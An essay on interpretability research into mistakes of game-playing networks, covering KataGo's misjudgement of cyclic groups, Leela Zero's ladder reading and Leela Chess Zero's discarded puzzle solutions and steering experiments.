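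More important for blind spots, a grandmaster's move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero misjudged a whole class of positions, this method could extract the misjudgement as a concept and teach it to the grandmasters as superior knowledge. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero forced the draw at once, and a grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves kept some winning chances at no risk. AlphaZero hadn't blundered, since the game was a draw anyway, but the scoring could not record that a human might be right and AlphaZero wrong.

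Schut and colleagues mention the attack by Lan and colleagues as a reason to understand AlphaZero better, but did not use their own concepts to look for such weaknesses.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) came closest to the right subject, because it studied a Go network and a tactic that programs were known to misread. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because Leela Zero's network receives only the stones on the board, the recent moves and whose turn it is, so it has to compute ladders and liberties from those inputs.

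A ladder fails if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in its path, because the fleeing stones can connect to it and escape. Du made 50 pairs of artificial boards, each with the same ladder, and added a ladder breaker to one board in each pair. Leela Zero's policy network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. So the network handles these simple ladders correctly, and Du wanted to find out how.

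The method was to run the network on the board without a breaker while replacing some of its activations with those from the board with one. Du measured how much of the difference this produced:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the move that continues the ladder. An effect of 0 means the replaced activations don't matter, and an effect of 1 means they account for the whole difference.

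Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower a probability of about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. Leela Zero has 40 layers with 256 channels each, so it is striking that so much depends on one channel so early in the network. Information can travel only two points per layer in each direction, so the network detects the breaker almost as early as it could.

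Much of the process remained unexplained. Channel 118 behaved almost identically when Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, which shows that it doesn't recognise ladders. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form the channel's signal, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect. The study also left out search and covered ladders running in only one of four directions, because the network has separate machinery for each direction.

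Du's ladders were simple, and Leela Zero reads them well, but the findings suggest looking for mistakes in ladders with distant breakers. Information can travel only about ten points in five layers, so channel 118 can't register a breaker farther away than that. Later layers would have to detect it, and might do so less reliably. Du averaged the results over all 50 pairs, so they don't show whether long ladders cause more errors.

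In one case, Du did predict odd behaviour from the network's internals. Du found from the weights that the network stores most of its information about passing along the top edge of its board-shaped channels, but that activity in the third row from the bottom also makes a pass slightly more likely. Du therefore expected that the network would be more likely to pass when a position's best moves were in that row, but not when the position was rotated. Rotation makes no difference under the rules of Go, yet the network gave passing two to three times as high a probability in the original position as in the rotated copies.

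This was a successful prediction, because Du named the kind of position and then confirmed the effect. But the boards were artificial, and doubling or tripling a small probability may not change any move. Nothing in the experiment suggests that an opponent could use this quirk to win.

Du knew about the cyclic attack by then and suggested looking for a liberty-counting mechanism that could explain it. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion from early 2023, Du thought it was "likely not that hard" to get a rough idea of why the attack works. However, a group on a related research programme had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting.

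### Why such studies tend to miss blind spots

The simplest reason is that they use ordinary positions, where blind spots are rare. In the same discussion, Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large loop that isn't already safe. Suppose researchers used 100,000 random positions from ordinary games to test how accurately a Go network judges whether groups are safe. If 0.1% of the games contained a vulnerable loop, and it was on the board for a tenth of each of those games, about ten of the positions would include one. The network could misjudge all ten and its measured accuracy would drop by only 0.01 percentage points.

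Researchers can study a rare concept if they know to look for it. McGrath and colleagues balanced their data for yes-or-no concepts so that half of the positions contained the concept, even if it was uncommon in play. They could do this only because they had already written a function to detect each concept. Nobody studying a Go network would have written one for large loops without suspecting that loops mattered.

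Schut and colleagues did not need names, but they used AlphaZero's choices as the standard. Du got around the problem of rarity by building artificial boards, but designed them around a tactic that players already knew, and Leela Zero handled them correctly. None of these methods would reveal a class of positions that is rare, has no name and leads the program to the wrong answer.

None of these researchers was looking for weaknesses, so the fact that they didn't mention cyclic groups is only weak evidence against interpretability as a way of finding faults. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero's knowledge resembles ours, Schut and colleagues wanted to learn from it, and Du wanted to explain something the network does well. Later work on Leela Chess Zero did look inside the network for mistakes, specifically cases where its later layers override a correct solution.

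Still, people knew enough about these networks in 2022 to have suspected a problem with loops. Wu wrote after the attack that the problem was intuitive "in retrospect", given how convolutional networks pass information from point to point. That reasoning requires only knowledge of the network's design, not probes or steering. Apparently nobody used it to predict the weakness, which was much easier to explain once the kind of position was known.

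### Whether newer work tests its explanations on attacks

Researchers now know about cyclic groups and have plenty of lost games to work with, so a new method for explaining Go programs could easily include them in its tests. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, published in October 2026, did not. Their method, BinProp, asks a language model to write short Python functions that check whether a position has some feature, such as a dangerous passed pawn. It keeps a function $f$ if the feature is more common in winning positions $W$ than in losing positions $L$ by more than one percentage point:

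$$\Delta(f)=\Pr[f=1\mid W]-\Pr[f=1\mid L]>0.01$$

It also rejects most functions that largely duplicate an existing one. BinProp explains why a program prefers one move to another by selecting the features that best distinguish the positions that can follow one move from those that can follow the other.

Press and Golubev guarded against superficial explanations by testing features on three groups of new positions: those that follow the better move, those that follow the worse one, and "nearby negatives", where play starts with the better move but a later error loses the advantage. A feature's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. In chess, the best language model scored 29.6% with BinProp and 3.1% when simply asked for an explanation. In Go, it scored 31.4% with BinProp and 15.9% without. Fifteen titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of their choices,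 though with so few players this could be chance.

These tests evaluate the explanation rather than the program it is meant to explain. The Go positions came from expert games and continuations of them, and KataGo's evaluations determined which positions counted as winning. BinProp doesn't use the network's activations, and Press and Golubev don't claim that their features reproduce the network's reasoning.

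Some of the features would still be useful for examining the cyclic attack. One checks which side has more stones in groups with at most two liberties left. A short program can count liberties correctly whether or not a group forms a loop, so this feature could flag a cyclic group in danger while KataGo's estimated chance of winning is still high. In BinProp's tests, such a disagreement would count against the feature, because the label comes from KataGo. Someone looking for blind spots would want to collect these disagreements and check them with deeper search or a strong human player.

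## Finding mistakes by examining a network's internals

The strongest evidence that researchers can find mistakes by studying a network's internals comes from work on Leela Chess Zero. That work builds on an earlier discovery that Leela's network looks a few moves ahead before any search begins.

### How the network looks ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies Leela's policy network without search. The network alone is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has a 64×64 table of weights that sets how much each square receives from every other square.

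The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles in which only one first move wins, and which Leela solves but a smaller version of it does not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that Leela no longer favours that move. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing the activations of one square at a time with those from the altered board, much as Du did with ladders. About two-thirds of the way through the network, the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply mattered far more than most. Replacing its activations had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. A probe could identify this second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

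One attention head carries much of this information back to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single entry in its table to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth. The network also seems to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the type of position. For example, the attention head found by Jenner and colleagues matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

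Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their study could not reveal mistakes. But it gave other researchers a way to test whether the network had computed a solution but failed to play it.

### Solutions that the network drops

The first version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, August 2025) reported many puzzles that the network's middle layers solve but the full network gets wrong. Later revisions, up to November 2026, add a possible explanation and a way to recover most of the lost solutions.

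The method reads a preferred move from each layer. To read the eighth layer, for example, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the steps that rescale the activations. They then fed the result into the part of the network that produces move probabilities. This shows roughly what the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

The network was not trained to work with its later layers skipped, so these readings might have been meaningless. To check, the researchers ran a tournament between the readings. The reading taken before the first layer had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 1117 after twelve of the 15 layers, 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. The readings contain chess knowledge, but most play badly.

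The preferred move often changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves, a winning knight sacrifice is the top choice at the seventh layer, with 27%. By the tenth layer, a queen check that simply loses the queen leads with 49%. A rook move leads at the thirteenth layer, but the sacrifice then regains the lead and finishes at 88%.

In other puzzles, the right move doesn't return. Sandmann and colleagues searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for difficult ones where the winning first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution, once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 positions, which they call forgotten puzzles. Four other Leela networks also lose solutions this way.

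The selection of forgotten puzzles has a weakness, because with so many layers to read, a weak layer may favour the right move by luck. The penultimate layer ranks the right move first in only 43.7% of these puzzles. So it was important to check whether the network had really worked out the solutions.

The researchers repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. Replacing the activations on the square where the second move would land had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test. Probes identified the second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solves.

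The most direct check used 2,068 puzzles that showed this effect and in which the right move still ranked first at the penultimate layer. Setting the one important entry in the attention head to zero removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero. A second head partly duplicates the first, and setting the matching entries in both to zero raised the figure to 44.4%.

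This is good evidence that the network sometimes finds the answer by looking ahead and then discards it in the last layer. It's less clear how often this happens. The 44.4% figure could be too low, because the information may also travel by other routes, or too high, because a simpler rule of thumb may have favoured the right move in some puzzles.

### A late shift towards safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. To test this, they took scores for features such as king safety from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done. Instead of training probes, they measured how much the moves favoured by each layer would change these scores:

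$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $c(s)$ is the score in the current position, and $c(s_m)$ is the score after the move. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The last few layers leaned more towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

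The forgotten puzzles fit this pattern. The winning first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of them, but in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

To test whether caution causes the mistakes, the researchers used steering. For each feature, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the output's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations on every square:

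$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

Here $h$ is the original set of activations, $\hat v$ is the direction, $\bar n$ is the average size of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the preference.

The best results came from steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, with $\alpha=-0.5$ at the penultimate layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, so the gain isn't just from picking the best setting. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding a few that were also in the general set. Steering in random directions helped much less.

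These results support the idea that too much caution contributes to the mistakes, but with steering the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. The published percentages imply that about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles were forgotten ones, and that nearly half of the newly solved puzzles had not been forgotten. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression.

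Sandmann and colleagues considered the related objection that their directions might merely favour captures and checks. Features that distinguish these moves from others did tend to work better for steering, but the direction for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than that tendency alone would predict.

### What steering costs

With steering at $\alpha=-0.5$, the network solved 519 more puzzles in the general set but failed 129 that it had solved before, or about 1.5% of the puzzles it originally got right.

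Steering seems to do little harm on puzzles, but puzzles are a poor guide to ordinary play. Every puzzle has a winning move, often a sacrifice, whereas most sacrifices in ordinary positions are bad. Sandmann and colleagues measured the effect of steering on puzzles, not in whole games, so their results don't show whether the steered network plays better chess. I expect steering to do more harm in quiet positions, where caution is usually right.

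Removing the last layer altogether would weaken the network. The layer adds about 600 rating points in the tournament, and without it the network solves only 76.7% of the difficult puzzles that the full network solves.

The researchers also checked what the network would have learned about these positions from Leela's normal training. They ran the search used in self-play on each forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so the training target would have been correct. They think these positions most likely never came up in training. If so, adding similar positions to the training data is an obvious alternative to steering.

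### What search already corrects

The results so far are for the network playing without search. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles, once with the normal network and once with move probabilities read from the penultimate layer. The table shows how often each version played the winning first move.

| Maximum visits | Normal network | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|
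| 1 (no search) | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search corrects more than half of these mistakes with eight visits and nearly all of them with 2,048. With few visits, search does better on these puzzles when it uses the penultimate layer, but the advantage almost disappears as the number of visits grows. The researchers didn't report running search with the steered network.

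Search works well here because only one of the network's two outputs is badly wrong. The winning move still has a median probability of 16%, so the search tries it early. The value network's average estimate of the chance of winning then rises from 21.6% in the puzzle position to 75.6% after the winning move.

More search helps far less against the cyclic attack, because KataGo's value network usually misses the danger until just before the capture.

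### One hesitation over a mate in one

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a single mistake by BT4, a newer Leela network, in more detail. Its method replaces each part of the network with an approximation that uses only a few active features at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one is active on exactly the squares that hold the player's own pawns.

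In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that gives check and 26.1% to a different queen capture.

When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%, even though the pawn seems to have nothing to do with the mate. The probability rose to 90.6% when they left the pawn in place but switched off the pawn feature on that square.

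Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. The pawn protects White's queen and stands in front of the king, and they argue that this makes the network less sensitive to the immediate win. They tested parts of this explanation by changing other features. Weakening a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the mating move's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. Making another square look exposed to a rook attack lowered the probability of the preferred pawn capture by 3.2 points.

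These effects go in the predicted direction, but they are small compared with the 62-point change from switching off the pawn feature. That larger change confirms that the hesitation depends on the pawn but doesn't explain why, because switching off a feature that detects the pawn is nearly the same as removing the pawn.

A single case can show that a mistake exists and suggest a cause, but it can't show how common the mistake is or whether the same cause explains other mistakes. Encouragingly, Sandmann and colleagues also found excessive caution in a different Leela network, using a different method. Predicting new mistakes would be a better test. For example, if protecting the queen distracts the network, it should hesitate more often over other mates in one when a pawn protects the queen. Researchers could check this on a large set of puzzles without looking inside the network again.

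The full engine would almost certainly find this mate. Leela's search should very quickly visit a move with a probability of 28.8%, and it scores checkmate exactly instead of using the value network's estimate.

### When a probe misleads

In the Leela studies, researchers changed activations and observed how the output changed. Work on another kind of chess network shows what can happen when an attack relies only on a probe.

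Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks, which work like language models, on games written as lists of moves. The networks aren't given the board position and have no built-in rules, so they sometimes choose illegal moves. The researchers attacked them with an adversary that plays White, always moves legally, and succeeds if the network replies with an illegal move.

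The strongest attack looks one move ahead and chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another attack uses a probe that reads the positions of the pieces from the network's last layer, and chooses the move that makes the probe's reading least accurate. If the network relies on the positions the probe reads to choose its moves, this attack should produce many illegal moves.

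The table shows success rates against four setups. All four use networks trained in the standard way, to predict the next item in the list. In the last two, the game began with random legal moves, which produced positions unlike those in the network's training data.

| Training games and start of game | Attack on move output | Attack on probe | Random legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 99.6% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
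| 10 million random games | 97.2% | 54.1% | 67.3% |
| 16 million human games, 20 random moves first | 66.7% | 8.0% | 24.4% |
| 16 million human games, 60 random moves first | 86.4% | 24.5% | 49.5% |

In all four setups, attacking the probe worked worse than playing at random. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity compared two gradients, which measure how a change in the activations would affect the probe's error and the error in predicting moves. The gradients were almost at right angles in every network, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Changing the activations to confuse the probe would therefore have little effect on the network's choice of move.

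Even when the attack on the probe succeeded, it usually didn't work as intended. For networks trained on the three largest datasets, more than 80% of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe read. In those cases, the activations contained the information needed to reject the move, but the network played it anyway. This resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the network has useful information that doesn't determine the output.

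But the probe read only the last layer, so earlier layers may still use information about the board. These networks also differ greatly from Leela, whose policy output excludes illegal moves. The study is a good reason to distrust an attack or repair based only on a probe, but it doesn't undermine the experiments that directly changed Leela's activations.

### Predicted failures in a platform game

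In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) used a network's internals to predict its failures, though they had created those failures themselves. They trained a small convolutional network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They then used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to an output, to find which objects affected the network's choices and its estimate of success.

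The trained network failed about one level in 200. Attribution usually helped the researchers understand these failures, but only after they had happened. One failure happened because a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw and the network had no memory of earlier frames. The researchers also found small errors in the network's estimates by looking for moments when the results didn't match them, and then used attribution to explain the errors. Once, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network misclassified a background shape as a coin.

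To test their understanding, the researchers edited the network's weights so that it no longer responded to the feature they believed detected buzzsaws. If they were right, the network should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Across 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%.

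This is a clear success for the explanation, because the researchers predicted a specific effect and then observed it. But the explanation was incomplete, because the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers hadn't found. When they made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them, far more than the edited network did.

### Whether opponents could exploit these mistakes

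The Leela mistakes matter most when the network plays without search. In the forgotten puzzles, it assigns an average of 27% of its probability to moves that a recent version of Stockfish evaluates as leaving it more than two pawns behind. An opponent who could reliably reach such positions might gain a lot, but would have to enter a losing position on purpose and rely on the network to miss the win. None of these studies trained an opponent to try this.

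It's also unclear whether most forgotten puzzles count as blind spots. Sandmann and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that a smaller Leela network finds difficult, and many human amateurs might miss the solutions too. The mate in one that Lin and colleagues studied is a better candidate, since a beginner who checked every capture would find it, but it is only one position.

There is little evidence that the full engine has an exploitable weakness. At 2,048 visits, Leela misses the winning move in fewer than 80 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and an opponent would still have to steer the game into one of those positions.

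The most promising places to look for a real blind spot in Leela are 49 forgotten puzzles in which even the self-play search doesn't favour the winning move. Stockfish confirms that the move wins in all of them, but in most, Leela's value network evaluates the resulting position as lost, so both of the network's outputs are wrong, as they are when KataGo misjudges a cyclic group. Sandmann and colleagues identified these 49 by comparing the search's choice with the known solution, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Studying the network's internals might still help explain these failures, particularly if they share a pattern that an opponent could recreate.

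## Explaining why the network misjudges cyclic groups

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has offered the most detailed explanation. He thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This works for groups that branch, but on a loop the totals keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties again. Several observations fit this idea, but nobody has found the counting process inside the network, and experiments with other kinds of network suggest that Wu's idea is at most part of the explanation.

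### How counting goes wrong on a loop

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each layer passes information only to neighbouring points. A simple way to count a group's liberties under this limit is to keep two running totals, one for each direction along the group. Suppose the total arriving at a stone from the east is 3, the total from the west is 1, and the stone has one liberty of its own. Then the total continuing west is 4, the total continuing east is 2, and the stone's count for the whole group is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

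For stones numbered in order along a chain or ring, let $l_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. The total that reaches stone $i$ from the lower-numbered side after $t$ layers is

$$R_i(t)=l_{i-1}+R_{i-1}(t-1),\qquad R_i(0)=0$$

The total from the other side, $L_i(t)$, works the same way, and the stone's count is $l_i+R_i(t)+L_i(t)$. In a chain, both totals stop growing once they include everything up to the ends, but in a ring they never stop growing because there are no ends.

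In this example, a ring of 12 stones, numbered 0 to 11, has two liberties, one next to stone 3 and one next to stone 7. To keep the sums simple, we assume that each liberty touches only one stone, and we ignore whatever is inside the ring. Stone 0 has no liberty of its own. The table shows its count in the closed ring, and again after an enemy stone replaces stone 10, which breaks the ring without changing the number of liberties.

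| Layers | Count at stone 0, ring closed | Count at stone 0, ring broken |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 8 | 2 |

After 24 layers, the totals have gone round the closed ring twice in each direction, so each liberty is counted four times and the stone's total is 8 instead of 2. In the broken ring, the stone's total settles at the correct value.

This example only illustrates the idea. It does not come from KataGo's weights, and it leaves out the network's whole-board shortcuts.

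To count correctly on a loop, the network would need to track which liberties it has already counted. Wu argues that this is harder to learn and would take up more of the network's capacity, for very little benefit, because large loops in danger are so rare. The stones around a one-point eye also form a loop, but it is small enough for a few layers to cover and appears in almost every game, so learning it separately is worthwhile.

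If KataGo did count this way, its error would depend on the length of the loop. With the same 24 layers, it would count 4 for a ring of 24 stones and usually the correct 2 for a ring of 48, because the totals from the two sides would only just meet. Researchers could test this with artificial boards, but apparently nobody has published such a test.

### What KataGo might be counting

The example can't be literally true of KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* lists three input channels that mark stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, so KataGo's network would receive the correct count for this ring as input. Wu once wrote on a Go forum that, as far as he could tell, supplying these counts entirely removed blind spots about shortages of liberties.

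The network may be counting something less exact. Commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu suggested that networks probably track what Go players call fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. If a group has two liberties, but the opponent must make a connecting move elsewhere before safely filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group the group is racing against. KataGo's liberty inputs don't include this number, so the network has to compute it.

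In the same comment, Wu recommended studying eyes instead of liberties, because his own experiments suggested that the network makes the same mistake with both. In the training data, groups with two or more eyes almost always survive. If a loop has one eye and the network counts it twice, a doomed group will look completely safe. Having many liberties is weaker evidence of survival, since a surrounded group without eyes can still die if the groups around it are alive. Miscounted eyes therefore seem to explain KataGo's near-certainty that it is winning better than miscounted liberties do.

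The network may not have a single counting method to find. Wu pointed to positions where Leela Zero can't detect that an opponent could capture a large group on the next move. He took them as a sign that these networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb that almost always work, rather than one general, correct procedure.

### Evidence from breaking the loop

Small edits to the board give the best evidence that the loop matters. Wu compared positions in which one group surrounds another and found that KataGo misjudged them when the surrounding group linked back to itself. When he broke the link but left the inner group trapped, the misjudgement usually went away. It made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside the loop or between it and the inner group.

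Wang and colleagues made a similar edit to a position from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, changing the colour of one stone to break the loop. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves, the groups' liberties and their life-or-death status the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a simpler position that the researchers built by hand.

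One commenter doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles those positions when there is no large loop and fails when there is one. This is a good argument that loops trigger the error, but it doesn't show that the network is counting anything twice. A network that had never learned what to do with large loops might respond the same way to the same edits.

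The error isn't specific to KataGo either. Wu manually entered test positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged the cyclic groups. He suspects that the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo reflect differences in playing style rather than better judgement of cyclic groups. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right.

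Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudges some groups that are one stone short of forming a loop, and they think the network probably treats them as loops. These errors are harder to explain, because liberty totals that pass only between touching stones would stop at the gap. Go players often treat nearby stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them, and the network may do so too. An adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained supports this idea, since it wins by capturing loops that include bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The opponent can't cut the pairs apart, because if they fill one point of the gap, the other player can fill the second.

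### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the misjudgement arises. They recorded activations in each main convolutional layer of nine versions of KataGo, evenly spaced through its training: the one they had attacked, four earlier ones and four later ones. Only the last two had trained on positions from the cyclic attack. None of the nine used search.

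The researchers first gave all nine networks the same cyclic position. The two that had trained on the attack differed much more from the attacked network than the others did. Ordinary training can't easily account for this, because the versions were spaced to have similar amounts of extra training. The networks were alike up to about layer 11, after which the newest one began to differ. The gap became pronounced from about layer 16, especially around layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the activations within each channel, both networks trained on the attack separated from the rest at about layer 21.

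Wang and colleagues infer that the misjudgement takes place in the later layers. That is plausible, but the layers that change during a repair need not be the ones that caused the fault. For example, an early layer could produce an inflated count, and training could change the later layers to correct for it.

Two of the 256 channels at layer 26 stood out, with activations that differed across the whole board between the attacked network and the newest network. The researchers call these channels M4 and K15, after their places in a grid of images. The researchers then looked at the attacked network alone, using pairs of nearly identical positions.

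| Pair of positions | Effect on the two channels |
|---|---|
| Hand-built position: doomed loop, closed or broken | Strong difference |
| Position from a human's game: doomed loop, closed or broken | Strong difference |
| Position based on an adversary's game: safe loop, closed or one move from closing | Weaker but clear difference |
| Control: near-loop already broken in both, last move changed | No unusual difference |

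The control shows that the channels do not respond to just any small change on the board. They respond to a loop even when the group is in no danger, though the difference is weaker in that case. The researchers suggest that this is because the group would be safe even without the illusion that the loop creates.

The channels might instead track the network's evaluation of the game. In the first two pairs, breaking the loop changed that evaluation as well as the shape on the board, so any channel that carries the evaluation would also change, even if it had nothing to do with loops. The control doesn't separate these possibilities, because it changes neither the loop nor who is winning. The sign of the activations also depends on whose turn it is, as it would if the channels tracked whether the player to move was ahead, but it might equally depend on which player owns the loop.

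Testing a pair of positions without loops, in which one stone decides whether a large group lives, would help distinguish the two. If M4 and K15 also respond strongly there, they probably reflect the network's evaluation rather than the cause of its mistake.

The most important limitation is that Wang and colleagues compared activations but did not change any. They suggest investigating the two channels further, and perhaps intervening on them, but say the root cause may lie elsewhere.

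The study of ladders in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* provides a suitable method. If replacing the values at M4 and K15 with those from the matching broken loop corrected the network's evaluation of a doomed loop, this would show that those values affect the evaluation. Repeating this layer by layer would show how early the difference between the two boards starts to affect the evaluation. To test Wu's hypothesis directly, researchers would also need to find channels whose values grow as the totals go round the loop.

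As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for cyclic groups.

### Whether the network represents loops

Tseng and colleagues write that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. They base this on how programs play, including programs that had trained on many cyclic attacks and still lost to new versions of the attack. The differences between these versions hardly matter to a human, and anyone who can beat one could almost certainly beat them all.

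The activation study makes the claim hard to accept if it means that nothing in the network distinguishes a loop from a similar shape without one. Closing the loop changed M4 and K15 even when the group was safe and the two boards differed little, so information that depends on the loop must reach layer 26.

But a probe might detect loops very accurately even if the network has no usable concept of a loop. Under Wu's hypothesis, the network wouldn't need to represent "this group forms a loop". The loop would only inflate a count, which would change later activations, and the probe could be picking up these side effects of the mistake.

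Both sets of results fit a narrower version of the claim, that the network has not learned a representation of loops that works across different shapes and leads to the right judgement. Researchers could test this by training a probe on some kinds of loop and checking whether it detects others, while keeping liberties and the safety of the groups the same. They would also need to check whether the network uses the information the probe detects.

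### Convolutions, scarce data and self-play

Wu's explanation is that convolutions make an incorrect method of counting easy to learn, and that loops are too rare for training to correct it. Others have put more weight on one of these causes, or blamed self-play instead.

A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post by Wang's team, suggested that convolutional networks may be unable to recognise loops in general. Training would then fix one form of the attack and leave the network open to another, "like squeezing a balloon". To test whether convolutions are the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional layers. It also lost to cyclic attacks. They concluded that convolutions are not the cause and named self-play as a likely remaining explanation.

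They reason that a program playing only against copies of itself may explore too little. If both copies evaluate a loop as safe, for example, neither is likely to try to capture it, so the result of the game won't expose the mistake. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by self-play. It became vulnerable to cyclic attacks early in its training and stayed vulnerable even as it got better at ordinary Go.

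Self-play can't be the whole explanation either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other replaced three of them with transformer blocks. Each network then played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions taken from the adversary's games with KataGo. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its 720 games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%.

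Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own the points involved at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The average squared error on cyclic groups was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. So the convolutional network's predictions were confidently wrong, while the mixed network's were on average about as accurate as always predicting 0. That is much better, but it isn't evidence that the mixed network had learned how loops work.

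Together, these experiments cover several combinations of network and training data.

| Network | Main design | Training games | Result on cyclic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Convolutions | Self-play | Misjudges them badly |
| Tseng and colleagues | Transformer | Self-play | Loses to cyclic attacks |
| Ju and colleagues | Convolutions | Human games | Misjudges them badly |
| Ju and colleagues | Both | Human games | Misjudges them less often |

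The error occurs even without a mainly convolutional design or self-play, so neither is necessary, though either could make it worse. Because Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on the same games, their comparison suggests that convolutions do make it worse. The mixed network was also better at predicting whether ladders would succeed, which also requires information from distant parts of the board. But it was the stronger player overall, the cyclic positions came from only 24 games, and the researchers describe only one trained network of each kind. The size of the difference may vary in other networks or positions.

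Scarce data is the best candidate for a cause shared by all four networks, since large loops in danger are rare in both human games and self-play. Wu found further support for this explanation when KataGo's training began to include a small number of cyclic positions. Within two months, the network's move choices and evaluations had changed dramatically in many such positions and were still improving.

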